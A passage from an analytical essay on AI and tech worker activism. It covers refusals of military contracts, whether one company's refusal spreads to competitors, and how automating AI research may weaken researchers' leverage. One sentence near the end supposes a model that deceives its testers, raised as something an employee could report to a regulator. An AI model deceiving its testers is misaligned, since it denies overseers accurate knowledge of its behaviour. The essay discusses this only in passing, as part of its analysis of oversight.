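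The records also contain much more ethical protest by professionals than by other workers. Boag and colleagues found that the archive's maintainers had tagged about half of white-collar actions, but fewer than one in eleven blue-collar actions, as related to ethics. People in insecure jobs may have the same moral concerns, but they often have to fight over pay and conditions first.

### When another company takes the work

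In seven of the twelve episodes, the customer had, or probably had, another supplier. Workers won a clear restriction in two of those seven, Maven and Microsoft's Israeli contract, but both times the customer found other companies to do at least some of the work. The most serious objection to campaigns against individual contracts is therefore that the customer can take the work elsewhere.

Lovely replies that workers at the other suppliers have leverage too, and that there is "immense power in examples and precedents". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose four companies can supply a system, and staff at each have a 50% chance of making their employer refuse. If the four decisions are independent, all four companies refuse only about 6% of the time. If a refusal by the first company raises the chance at each of the others to 80%, that figure rises to about 26%. The customer still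 finds a supplier in roughly three cases out of four.

Some refusals spread from one company to another. Boag and colleagues report that after the Never Again pledge, ten companies, including Facebook, Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly declined to build a Muslim registry. They argue that each company's announcement made the next one easier. In 2020, Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition system two days after IBM left the market.

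Other refusals did not spread to competitors. Microsoft and Amazon took on drone work after Google left Maven, and most of Anthropic's rivals accepted the Pentagon terms it had refused. No company had a contract for a Muslim registry, and by June 2020 huge protests had made police use of facial recognition embarrassing for every seller. The Pentagon, however, was a determined customer for Maven with a large budget, and in 2026 it was also punishing a company that refused. One company's refusal seems to make others more cautious when they would lose little by refusing too, or when the public is angry at all the suppliers at once.

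Precedents can also favour speed. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google's classified contract could make it normal to give the Pentagon powerful general-purpose AI with few limits, and that companies would find it hard to tighten the terms later. The researcher thought current models were too large and slow to run on something like a drone, and was more worried about future systems.

Refusing to supply a customer can delay a project, raise its cost or leave the customer with a worse product, even if another company takes over the work. Those effects should be larger when only a few companies can do the work, as with frontier models. A lab that slows its own research faces a different problem, because a competitor may reach the same capability first. Only a limit on all the leading labs would solve that.

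### When AI can do the researchers' jobs

Lab employees may not keep their leverage for long. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, written in May 2026, Lovely argues that researchers are powerful because companies cannot train better models without them. But the labs are also trying to build AI that can do AI research. If they succeed, a company will be able to replace its most expensive employees with computer chips, and threatening to resign will give those employees much less leverage. Lovely expects this to take longer than some people in the industry do, but urges researchers to use their power while they have it.

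By September 2026, AI agents were doing roughly three times as much work as people in OpenAI's research organisation. A short strike would probably have disrupted the company's research less than it would have a few years earlier, because the agents could have continued some of the work. But the company could not necessarily have done without three-quarters of its researchers, since people still had to choose the problems and judge the results.

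Partial automation could also give a few people more leverage. If AI agents do the routine work, a lab may depend heavily on the small group who direct them and check whether a new model is safe. But a small group is easier to pay off, watch or replace than a large workforce. Engineers who do routine work are likely to lose their leverage first. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that tech companies think AI may be able to replace engineers.

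Automation would do less damage to the leverage that employees get from what they know. An employee who finds that a model deceives its testers can still tell a regulator, even if the company no longer needs that employee's research. Publicity did more than any threat of a work stoppage to end OpenAI's exit agreements and Microsoft's services to the Israeli unit. But a lab with fewer human employees would have fewer witnesses, and those who remained might see less of the work because AI agents did much of it.

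Lovely thinks AI workers now have enough leverage to influence whether a company signs a Pentagon contract, but probably not enough to turn it away from its main goal of building AI that replaces human labour. The record so far supports this. Staff have changed contracts, policies and leaders, but no collective action is known to have made a frontier lab stop training a more capable model.

Other groups have power that doesn't depend on a shortage of researchers. *Who Can Say No?* points to legislatures that fund AI programmes, large investors, and the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use the models. Each could demand to know who inside a lab has the authority to stop a dangerous system. If researchers expect their bargaining power to fade, they have good reason to use it to secure rules that these groups can enforce, because a company can break a voluntary promise more easily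 once it no longer needs the researchers who secured it.
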